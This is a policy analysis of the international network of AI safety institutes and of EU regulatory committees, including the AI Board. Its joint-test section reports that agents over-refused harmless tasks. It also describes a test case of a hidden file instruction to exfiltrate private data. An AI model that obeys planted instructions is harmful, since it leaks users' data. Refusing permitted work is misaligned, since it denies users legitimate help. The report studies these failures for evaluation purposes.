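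The United States was the network's first chair. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute, resigned after President Trump took office, and the chair stayed vacant for months, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a report in the Korean trade publication THE AI. In July 2025 the members met in Vancouver and elected Oliver Ilott, the head of the UK institute, to take over that November.

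Members also argued about the network's name. The US and UK institutes had both dropped "Safety" from their own names. For the network's name, the US institute proposed replacing it with "Standards", and the UK institute proposed "Security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the Korean institute confirmed that members had not approved a change.

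In San Diego in December 2025, the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the UK institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, which suggests that the role belongs to the country and not to the person elected in July. Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and gathered in Seoul that July.

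Neither the mission statement nor the December announcement contains a voting rule, conditions for admitting a member or a term of office for the coordinator. CSIS described the default in 2024 as consensus or opting in, with no member above the others. Opting in works well for a joint test, because the institutes that want to run it can start, but not for a question that needs one answer for everybody, such as the network's name. It is also unclear what a member's absence from a meeting means. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine members at the Vancouver meeting, not including Kenya.

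### Ten members with different mandates

The members' powers and home institutions differ widely. The table covers six of them and relies mainly on CSIS's description from 2024.

| Member | Where it sits | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission's AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and evaluates models |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests advanced models with developers' agreement |
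| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Tests models with developers' agreement and writes voluntary guidelines |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Studies evaluation methods and works on standards |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research and testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing |

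Only the EU's member had a regulatory role. Most of the others planned to do research, run tests and publish guidance. Their budgets were mostly around $10 million a year, but the UK's was about $65 million. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set up an institute, though both have since done so.

These differences limit what members can share. If the UK institute passed its findings on unreleased models to the whole network, one recipient would have enforcement powers, and a developer might stop cooperating. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) gives this as one reason to keep access to unreleased models between a company and a single institute.

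Its members' mandates also limit which questions the network can usefully answer. The members could measure whether a panic detector recognises fear as reliably in Korean as in English. But the law determines whether an employer may use the detector, and nine of the ten members have no power to enforce it.

### A joint test of AI agents

The network coordinates mainly through joint tests rather than decisions, and has published three of them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that these tests suit cooperation agreements because evaluations give decision-makers a shared language for discussing AI safety.

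The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot testing exercise led by the US, UK and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

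The third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the results. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

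#### Fraud and leaks

The institutes ran the first strand as follows:

1. They took most of the tasks from public test sets and adapted them for agents. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. They translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu.
3. Singapore ran two models as agents on its own testing platform.
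4. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely.
5. People at the institutes judged the same runs, with the models' verdicts kept on a separate sheet.

The criteria for passing depended on the task. An agent asked to find a fake passport had to refuse. If the user's request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to send out private data, the agent had to do the work and ignore the instruction. If the request was vague, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name, the agent had to finish safely or ask for clarification.

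| Model | Measure | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Larger closed model, as agent | Share of tasks passed | 33% to 57%, average 46% |
| Smaller open model, as agent | Share of tasks passed | 14% to 35%, average 23% |
| Large closed model, as judge | Disagreement with human judges | 15% to 36% |
| Smaller open model, as judge | Disagreement with human judges | 23% to 41% |

The low pass rates include cases in which an agent did no harm but refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. In English, these failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. The sample was also small. A difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks, and each model attempted each task only once.

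The figures for the judging models matter more to an oversight body, because automated judging makes large tests affordable. These models were usually more lenient than people. For example, some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The human judges also disagreed with one another over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and over whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before a test begins. In the AI Board, Latvia and Italy would have to argue about a similar borderline case as a matter of law. The institutes only needed a definition for one test, which is much easier to agree on.

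The disagreements are a reason not to extend cooperation too soon. *Safer together*, an essay by the think tank The Future Society, proposes that institutes recognise one another's evaluations so that developers don't have to repeat the same test in several countries. That would save a lot of work, but an institute can hardly rely on a foreign institute's judgement if its own staff would have judged the same run differently.

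#### Cybersecurity

In the second strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises from two public test sets. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the result. The choice of test set mattered most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

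Running each exercise up to five times made the results more certain, but five more runs added little. The models also gained little from processing more than about a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An institute with little money could have used these findings to make a similar test much cheaper. Agents have improved greatly since mid-2025 and can work usefully for much longer, so the token figure is probably out of date.

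### Agreed principles and open questions

The network also publishes what its members agree on and, unusually, what they don't. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, lists eight areas of consensus. Members agree, among other things, that evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

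Some of this is too general to settle an argument. No institute would defend testing a model for no reason. The five open questions are more informative, because they show where agreement ran out:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could cause real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- which information to share and which to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
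- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

The network recorded that participants had not agreed on report templates, whereas a committee that votes might have produced a weak compromise. Individual members then answered some of the unresolved questions under their own names, which required nobody else's consent. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three of these answers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian innovation ministry (ISED), Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold details such as test data on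 biological weapons.

The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026, in time for the Seoul meeting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments, and covers the work from choosing a test to correcting faulty code. One of its firmer recommendations is to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which is sensible given how often the models used as judges had erred a year earlier.

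The guidance covers only existing tests that software can score. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. The members had tested agents together in 2025 but were not ready to issue common advice on them. After Seoul they planned to give agents particular attention in further guidance.

The network's guidance also relies heavily on a draft by NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the consensus areas reflected many of the US centre's own efforts. The United States had missed the latest joint test but still had considerable influence on the guidance because it brought a text that others could build on. The AI Office has a similar advantage on the AI Board because it serves as the secretariat. In the network, any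 member with enough staff to write the first draft can gain this advantage.

### The 2024 proposal and what members adopted

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo, who worked on AI policy at a think tank, described the network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for eligibility or decisions. They proposed a structure with three tiers:

- Core members would have an established safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shared.
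- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety was just beginning. They could join working groups and watch decisions being made, but not vote.
- Observers would include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, which would contribute to particular projects.

The members have adopted little of this formally, at least in public.

| | 2024 proposal | Position in late 2026 |
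|---|---|---|
| Membership | Three tiers, with votes only for core members | The ten founding members, with no published tiers |
| Secretariat | Permanent places, probably for the UK and US, and one to three rotating places | The UK as coordinator |
| Working groups | Standing groups for lasting priorities and temporary groups for single projects | Joint tests and papers, each with one or more lead members |
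| Companies | Observers in selected groups | Guests at technical meetings |
| China | Associate member, or Chinese institutions as observers | Outside the network |

The joint tests closely resemble the proposed temporary groups, since members join for one project and finish with a report. Members chose a simpler arrangement for the secretariat. *Safer together* compares a secretariat that rotates, one that stays in a single country and one inside an organisation such as the OECD. A single country offers continuity, but other members may suspect it of setting the priorities. The UK has the single-country role for now, but AISI refers to the UK's role "in 2026", so it may pass to another member.

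#### Companies

The 2024 proposal would have admitted companies only to groups that needed their expertise and excluded them from discussions of the network's priorities. It also suggested admitting only companies that honoured their voluntary safety commitments. In practice, industry representatives attended the San Diego and Seoul meetings, and civil society groups joined them in Seoul. Guests have no right to return, which limits their influence over the network. But formal conditions would have made it easier for outsiders to see which discussions companies could influence.

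#### China

Associate membership would have let China cooperate on safety without giving it a vote or full access to shared material. The alternative was to admit particular institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used testing platform. Neither has happened, and the US centre's stated aims for its work in the network include countering "authoritarian influence".

Meanwhile, the United States and China set up a direct dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. In November, the US Treasury secretary said the two governments would also discuss how to share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The incident channel was not yet working.

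Sharing test methods is the network's central task, so the other nine members have reason to want to take part. Most of the tasks in the 2025 test were already public, so a Chinese laboratory could join a similar test at little risk, and the obstacle to its joining is mainly political.

### Whether tiers would entrench the largest institutes

The main objection to the tiers is that they would have based lasting rules on the situation in 2024. Australia and Kenya had no institute then, so they might have started without a vote, though Australia later ran its own tests in both of the 2025 exercises. The permanent places look worse in hindsight because the United States would probably have held one, and its centre has since lost two directors within a few months. The proposal allowed for more rotation as other institutes matured, but permanent members would have had little reason to speed this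 up.

The network has no formal tiers, but its members' roles are unequal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the three joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but there is no record of its institute or Canada's running a model in these tests.

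Canada's position makes it hard to explain the division by money alone. Both institutes may have preferred to specialise, and the published reports may leave out some of their work. The division still had a practical drawback, because the automated judges did badly in Kiswahili and the Kenyan staff best placed to notice had no control over how those judges worked. India was not a member, so no Indian institute could check Hindi or Telugu.

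In the same study, Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a test, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. This would help a small institute more than a vote would, since the network seldom votes. It would also make tests slower and more expensive, since each institute would need computing power and staff who could run them.

### Results that touch national security

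A test that shows how to make a model write a working cyberattack is useful to attackers as well as to other institutes. The 2024 proposal therefore advised sharing some methods only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence, and advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models.

Members have largely worked this way. The 2025 cybersecurity strand used open models and public exercises, so its report revealed little that an outsider could not have found. Members share more sensitive material through other channels. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share some of it through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Four of the network's ten members belong to that alliance.

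The UK institute, which coordinates the network, cannot count on access either. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure, which kept unreleased models from the institute. The administration reversed its position in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The British AI minister had lobbied for the change, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* recounts, and would not promise that it would last. Although the dispute was between two members of the network, ministers settled it.

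This leaves the network with the least sensitive part of the work. That work is still worth doing, because institutes that measure in the same way can compare results when their governments let them share. But a country that joins hoping for early warning about a dangerous model will probably have to get it elsewhere.

### When a government changes its mind

The US centre missed one of the network's joint testing exercises, although the cybersecurity strand used the centre's software. Five months later it hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft became the main basis for the 2026 guidance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, cites the US withdrawal from joint testing to argue that the network "has frayed" and that its coordinating role is increasingly nominal, but this record supports a milder conclusion. There is stronger evidence of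 decline in the fact that Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025, when every other member had still been willing to take part.

The US centre's condition is a bigger worry than its attendance, because an institute in its position can stay a member for years while contributing very little. The centre has changed its name twice, has no permanent head, and has a budget about an eighth the size of the UK institute's. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has also stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

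The lack of a legal basis has helped the network survive these changes. Members did not have to amend a treaty when two of them changed their names and priorities, and eight institutes and the EU's AI Office could continue testing without the United States. But it has also left the network vulnerable, as when it went months without a chair. Written terms of reference could name a deputy to take over when a chair resigns and set a deadline for members to choose a successor, though they could not stop a government from changing its institute's mandate.

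## Whether such committees change what national authorities do

Most of the evidence on whether coordinating committees change what national authorities do comes from older EU committees on food, securities and competition, because those authorities began enforcing the AI Act only in August 2026. Researchers have studied how officials behave in meetings more often than what their authorities do afterwards. Officials listen to one another, but it is much harder to show that their authorities then act differently.

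### How officials behave in meetings

#### The food committees

In 1997 the lawyer Christian Joerges and the political scientist Jürgen Neyer argued that officials in EU food committees often reasoned together about shared problems instead of trading national concessions. They called this "deliberative supranationalism".

The study's main case was the Standing Committee on Foodstuffs, a comitology committee in which national officials voted on the Commission's draft food rules. The researchers had carried out 45 interviews, sent out about 100 questionnaires and examined hundreds of documents, but the results were still preliminary. Many of the same officials met for years, both in the committee and while negotiating new laws, and came to understand each country's problems in applying the rules. Their governments often had no firm view on a technical question and left the officials to decide.

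Other findings were less positive. The Commission controlled the agenda and sometimes gave countries only a few weeks to consult at home. All but one of the delegates who responded complained that it pushed too hard for results or overused its powers. Scientific evidence mattered a great deal in the discussions, so countries that could not produce any struggled to be heard.

Joerges and Neyer also accepted that nobody can measure how far an argument succeeds on its merits and how far it serves the interest behind it. If an Italian official uses accident statistics to argue for exempting panic detectors from the ban on emotion recognition, the other members cannot tell from the speech whether the official finds the figures convincing or is protecting an Italian manufacturer.

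The BSE (mad cow disease) crisis put the EU's food committees under much greater strain. *The Perils of committee governance* (2006) blames the EU's mismanagement of the crisis mainly on member states' parochial interests. Krapohl (2003) studied decisions on BSE between spring 2000 and spring 2001 and concluded that the rival theories describe different committees in the same system. The bargaining theory describes the committees through which governments oversee the Commission.

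Officials may therefore reason together about a food additive but bargain when beef exports are at stake. On the AI Board, they may likewise reason together about a guide to technical standards but bargain over an opinion that would take one country's software off the market.

#### A survey of 218 officials

In *The many faces of EU committee governance*, Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal (2003) surveyed 218 officials from 14 member states to find out whether they felt they were acting for their state, their profession or the EU. The officials filled in the questionnaire between 1997 and 1999, many of them at seminars on EU committees run by a training institute in Maastricht.

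Trondal's *EU Committee Governance and the Emerging Community Administration* gives detailed figures for comitology committees, the expert committees that advise the Commission on its proposals, and the Council working parties that prepare ministers' decisions.

| Share of officials who | Expert committees | Council working parties | Comitology committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt strong allegiance to their own government | 65% | 76% | 69% |
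| Felt strong allegiance to their own ministry or agency | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Felt strong allegiance to their profession and expertise | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Felt strong allegiance to the committee | 39% | 57% | 44% |
| Saw foreign colleagues mainly as government representatives | 45% | 77% | 74% |
| Saw foreign colleagues mainly as independent experts | 33% | 11% | 6% |
| Had clear instructions most of the time | 28% | 35% | 46% |

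Most officials reported several allegiances. National loyalties were generally the strongest, but a large minority also felt loyal to the committee, and in Council working parties a majority did. About 70% gave much consideration to foreign colleagues who had shown that they knew the subject, while 30% to 38% gave much consideration to colleagues because they came from large countries.

Even in comitology committees, fewer than half of the officials usually had clear instructions. Many could therefore change their minds during a meeting, but they could also agree to something that nobody at home had approved.

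Trondal warns that the sample was not representative. Of the 218 officials, 94 came from Spain and Sweden, one from Luxembourg and none from Italy. The answers also describe attitudes rather than conduct, and officials may flatter themselves. In comitology committees, 60% of officials felt strong allegiance to their own expertise, but only 6% saw their colleagues mainly as independent experts. The two questions differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the self-descriptions.

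The AI Board does not fit neatly into any of the three types. It gives advice, as an expert committee does, but the AI Act makes its members representatives of their states. If the old pattern holds, the Board's members will follow instructions more often than the specialists in its sub-groups, who will be more likely to be persuaded by argument.

### What regulators did at home

#### Securities standards

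*The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2011) examines whether regulators put a committee's non-binding texts into national rules. It covers the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), which operated from 2001 to 2010 and included 29 regulators from the 27 EU member states, Norway and Iceland.

The study covered three CESR standards and one set of guidelines, on subjects such as protecting investors and checking companies' accounts. CESR's own review panel had recorded whether each country had implemented each item fully, partly or not at all. Implementing an item meant turning the voluntary text into a compulsory national rule.

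Maggetti and Gilardi found five patterns in how countries adopted three standards, ranging from full adoption to none. Finland, Ireland and Portugal were among the full adopters, while Austria and Iceland had adopted none. A close fit with existing national rules did not explain the difference. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Greece and Cyprus all adopted the standards in full, although only the British and Irish rules had already been similar to them.

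The researchers had enough data to study the timing of adoption for one standard, which covers how regulators check the financial information that companies publish. They treated a regulator as central if it had spent many years alongside other regulators on CESR's board and in its permanent and working groups. Central regulators had adopted more of the standard by 2006, and most of the others had caught up by 2010. Maggetti and Gilardi conclude that close contact affected how quickly regulators adopted the standard more than how much of it they eventually adopted. They suspect that central regulators were better informed, and so more willing and able to adopt it.

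A regulator that cares about a subject will probably join more groups on it and change its rules sooner, even if the groups have no influence on it, which would also explain the figures. Regulators from older member states and from some countries with large financial industries were more central, which suggests that national interest led them to join. The statistical model that included centrality explained only about a quarter of the variation among 29 cases.

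The catching up is also weaker evidence of CESR's influence than it seems. Countries that had adopted everything by 2006 had no room to improve, so any progress by the others narrowed the gap. EU law had also required listed companies to use international accounting standards in their group accounts from 2005, so every regulator had to start checking compliance regardless of what CESR recommended.

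Maggetti and Gilardi chose CESR partly because it was among the most formal and powerful of these networks, and they expect other networks to do no better. In CESR's 2007 survey, three quarters of the regulators rated its influence on national regulation as quite high or very high, and none rated it as low. However, they were assessing their own committee and had little reason to rate it poorly.

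#### Competition authorities and their ministries

A committee may also change how much freedom a regulator has in its own country. *The effects of European regulatory networks on the bureaucratic autonomy* (Danielsen and Yesilkagit, 2014) looks for this effect in the European Competition Network by comparing the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. It draws on legal documents, earlier research and 15 interviews with officials from competition authorities and ministries.

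The European Competition Network became fully operational in May 2004, when the EU handed national authorities much of the work of enforcing its competition rules. The authorities must tell the European Commission about their investigations and send it their draft decisions. The network has no legal powers of its own, but the Commission can take a case away from a national authority.

Danielsen and Yesilkagit conclude that membership in the network strengthened the authorities' position. In the Netherlands and Sweden, the authorities handled cases in the network without their ministries. When the network discussed new legislation, the ministries had the formal lead but depended on the authorities, which had heard about the plans earlier and knew more about them. Norway's authority, which was not a full member, used the network's model when it proposed changes to the treatment of companies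 that confess to taking part in a cartel.

It is hard to tell how much of this independence came from the network. A national reform made the Dutch authority formally independent in 2005. Sweden's constitution already barred ministers from interfering in individual cases, and a 2004 law had limited the Norwegian ministry's powers. The Dutch government also took back some control in 2010, after the authority had imposed lower tariffs on the national gas company, by requiring it to submit some draft decisions to the minister for approval. This did not affect the department that handled the network's business.

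Independence does not guarantee consistency either. If the Latvian and Italian AI authorities became more independent of their ministries, each could more easily keep its own view of the panic detector. But their promises to each other would also be more reliable, because a minister could not easily overturn them.

#### What reviews of the research conclude

In 2018 Mastenbroek and Martinsen reviewed work on these administrative networks from four fields, including international relations and public administration. They found that researchers disagreed on whether networks improve how countries apply EU law. Some had documented networks spreading common standards, while others doubted that networks could do much. Most studies covered a few sectors, such as competition, telecoms and energy. The findings on regulators' independence came from only six countries: Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden,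 Finland, Denmark and Norway. A network could easily have a different effect on a small authority in Bulgaria or Greece.

A later study, *Internal network structures as opportunity structures*, reports from the literature that networks have done less to make national practices converge than to increase regulators' independence or reputation. Bach et al. (2016) point out that officials in such networks often deal with each other directly, with little supervision from ministries. This may explain why independence grows even where practices stay different.

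Convergence is not a fair test of every network, because an information-sharing network can do its job well without changing any decision. Martinsen, Mastenbroek and Schrama place networks on a scale that runs from sharing information, through exchanging data, to solving problems together. The AI Board's tasks include both sharing expertise and helping to align practice, so a researcher would have to assess these two tasks separately.

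### Adoption on paper and in practice

Maggetti and Gilardi call adoption a minimal test of a network's effectiveness. An authority can adopt a recommendation without following it during inspections. For example, the Board's market surveillance group might recommend that inspectors always check what data a panic detector sends to managers. If the Italian authority copied that sentence into its manual, a study of adoption would record full compliance. But inspectors with only half a day for each plant might look at the alarm, read the manufacturer's description and leave without asking about the monthly worker scores.

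Conversely, the authority might never formally adopt the recommendation, but its inspectors might start asking about scores because a Latvian colleague described the case to them. A study of written rules would count this as a failure.

A researcher could measure changes in practice by sending every authority the same invented case file before the Board issued an opinion, and a similar file a year later. If the authorities' answers had moved closer together, the opinion might have helped, but the researcher would have to rule out other causes, such as a court judgment or new Commission guidelines.

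It would be easier to tell whether a committee's help changes what authorities do if they received it at different times. For example, when the Board offers training with too few places for every authority, it could choose the first participants by lot and compare their later decisions with those of authorities still waiting. Choosing by lot would prevent the most enthusiastic authorities from all joining first, a problem that makes the results of voluntary cooperation hard to interpret. With only 27 countries, however, only a large effect would show up clearly.

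Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether these committees change what national authorities do. Networks of regulators usually keep their discussions confidential, as Maggetti and Gilardi note, and authorities have good reasons to protect case files. Researchers have therefore tended to study what they can see, such as membership lists and published rules. The AI Board could give a few researchers access to closed cases under a duty of confidentiality.

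### The AI record so far

#### Naming the authorities

Most member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities.

| Date | Position in the 27 member states |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 13 had announced no authorities, and 21 had not submitted an implementing law |
| September 2025 | 7 had named a single point of contact |
| November 2026 | 16 had still not properly named their authorities, and 6 of these had chosen none |

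The first row comes from *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, the second from Kroet and the third from the Greek press. The rows measure different things, so they do not show a steady trend. The July 2025 count relied on public documents, some machine-translated, and may have missed unannounced government decisions. Even so, no more than 11 countries had finished the job 15 months after the deadline.

Announcing a plan did not guarantee a result. Of the 14 countries with a plan in July 2025, Bulgaria's had been written by a minor party, and the country still had no national authority in November 2026.

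The Board had met four times before the deadline, but its members could not pass laws for their parliaments or settle disputes between ministers. The delays are therefore good evidence of what a committee of officials cannot do, but we can learn little from them about its influence on authorities that already exist. Martinsen, Schrama and Mastenbroek (2020) explain that the Commission also has limited powers over how member states carry out EU policies, and that its best-known tool is the infringement procedure.

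#### What the Board has published

In early December 2026, after ten Board meetings, the European Commission listed six documents that the Board had endorsed. Two were the assessments of the codes of practice, three were reports on technical standards, and one was the joint paper on medical devices.

The joint paper comes closest to guidance on how an authority should handle a case. The reports on standards are background reading for inspectors. None of the six documents interprets the bans, although the first of these bans had applied since February 2025 and the invented dispute over the panic detector is the kind of question they raise.

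The list understates the Board's work. It leaves out the rules of procedure that members endorsed in November 2026 and the comments that members make on the Commission's draft guidelines. Some of those comments may have changed more than a published opinion would have. The recommendations on AI literacy, which the Digital Omnibus has required from the Board since July 2026, were not on the list either, though the Board had held only two meetings since then.

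Six documents in just over two years is a modest output, but their effect depends more on whether inspectors use them than on how many there are. The Commission's list does not show whether any authority has relied on them in a case.

#### Joint supervision of medical AI

Medical AI will test coordination inside countries as well as between them. An AI authority and a medical device regulator may both have to supervise the same product, such as the version of the panic detector that alerts nurses in psychiatric clinics.

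In 2026 HealthAI, an organisation that works with governments on AI in health, published *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, a study of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. HealthAI held 20 semi-structured consultations, took part in expert discussions at a European health conference and analysed policy documents between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that none of the four countries had yet tested its plan for joint supervision in practice.

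The four countries' plans differ. Italy has passed a national AI law, for example, while France is building AI oversight into its existing health regulation. HealthAI recommends that AI authorities and device regulators hold joint exercises to find conflicts and gaps before the high-risk rules apply.

Such an exercise could be simple. Both authorities would receive the file on the clinic software and an invented report that the software had missed several panic attacks among women. Each would write down what it would ask the company to do and by when. If the device regulator wanted the software off the market immediately and the AI authority wanted it to stay in use while the company collected more data, they would need to agree on who decides.

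Organisations that certify devices also need to prepare. By October 2025, 51 of them had approval under the medical device rules, but to certify products under the AI Act they must show expertise in AI and data science. HealthAI describes their limited capacity as a critical bottleneck.

The study shows that joint supervision was untested, not that it would fail. Its sample was small, and it was supported by Roche and Philips, medical technology companies with an interest in how authorities supervise medical AI. The study was also finished before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices to August 2028. As of December 2026, authorities have about 20 months to hold the exercises, although they may now feel less urgency.

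### Conditions that recur where coordination worked

Coordination succeeded most clearly in competition and securities regulation. Several favourable conditions were present together in these fields, and no study has tested them one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

#### Binding rules in the background

Competition authorities cooperate in a network without legal powers, but they know that the Commission can take over a case. Yesilkagit (2011), in *Institutional Compliance, European Networks of Regulation, and the Bureaucratic Autonomy*, found a similar combination of network and law in a study of privacy in Dutch electronic health systems. Expertise from the European network of data protection authorities and the Dutch government's compliance with the EU's binding privacy directive both helped the Dutch authority gain autonomy.

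The Commission's power to settle disputes under the AI Act creates some of the same pressure to agree beforehand, but mainly when an authority restricts a product. An Italian inspector who clears the panic detector has less reason to seek Latvia's agreement first than one who restricts it.

#### The same institutions write and apply the text

A CESR official told Maggetti and Gilardi that representatives of the member regulators had written the standard on financial information in a working group, without outsiders. The same regulators were then responsible for adopting it in their own countries. They knew what they could apply, and had little reason to complain later that someone else had written an impractical rule.

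The AI Board is further from this model, because many delegations at its first meeting came entirely from ministries. Its market surveillance group fits better. Novelli and colleagues also expect EU rules to apply more uniformly where governments have moved tasks from ministries to separate agencies, which tend to build ties with their counterparts at EU level. They expect strong administrative capacity at EU level to influence national officials in a similar way.

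#### Staff with time for the committee

In Trondal's survey, 29% of officials spent at least half their working hours on EU committees, so staff shortages like those AI Board members have raised limit what a country can contribute.

Maggetti and Gilardi, however, found no statistically significant link between a securities regulator's number of employees and how central it was in the network. Having two or three people with time set aside for the committee may matter more. This is encouraging for a small AI authority, which cannot hire hundreds of inspectors but might spare one good engineer for a single sub-group.

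#### Expertise that members share

The food committees and the survey both show that expertise gives a country influence, so countries with little expertise can be shut out. Latvia could present its evidence on worker scores more effectively if it could ask an outside laboratory to test the software, and Italy would accept the result more readily if its engineers had helped design the test. The joint tests by AI safety institutes show that several countries can share such work, though the better-equipped institutes still do most of it.

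#### Review by other members

CESR's review panel compared what members had promised with what they had done, item by item, and made recommendations to regulators that fell behind. These reviews put pressure on members without giving CESR any power over them. They also produced the data that Maggetti and Gilardi later used to study the network.

The AI Board has no obvious equivalent. Its market surveillance group could start a small one by asking three authorities each year to let colleagues from other countries review ten closed cases. The reviewers would check whether the inspectors had followed the group's recommendations and, where they had not, ask why. An Italian inspector might have a good reason, for example that the manager at one plant never receives the scores. The group could then correct its recommendation.
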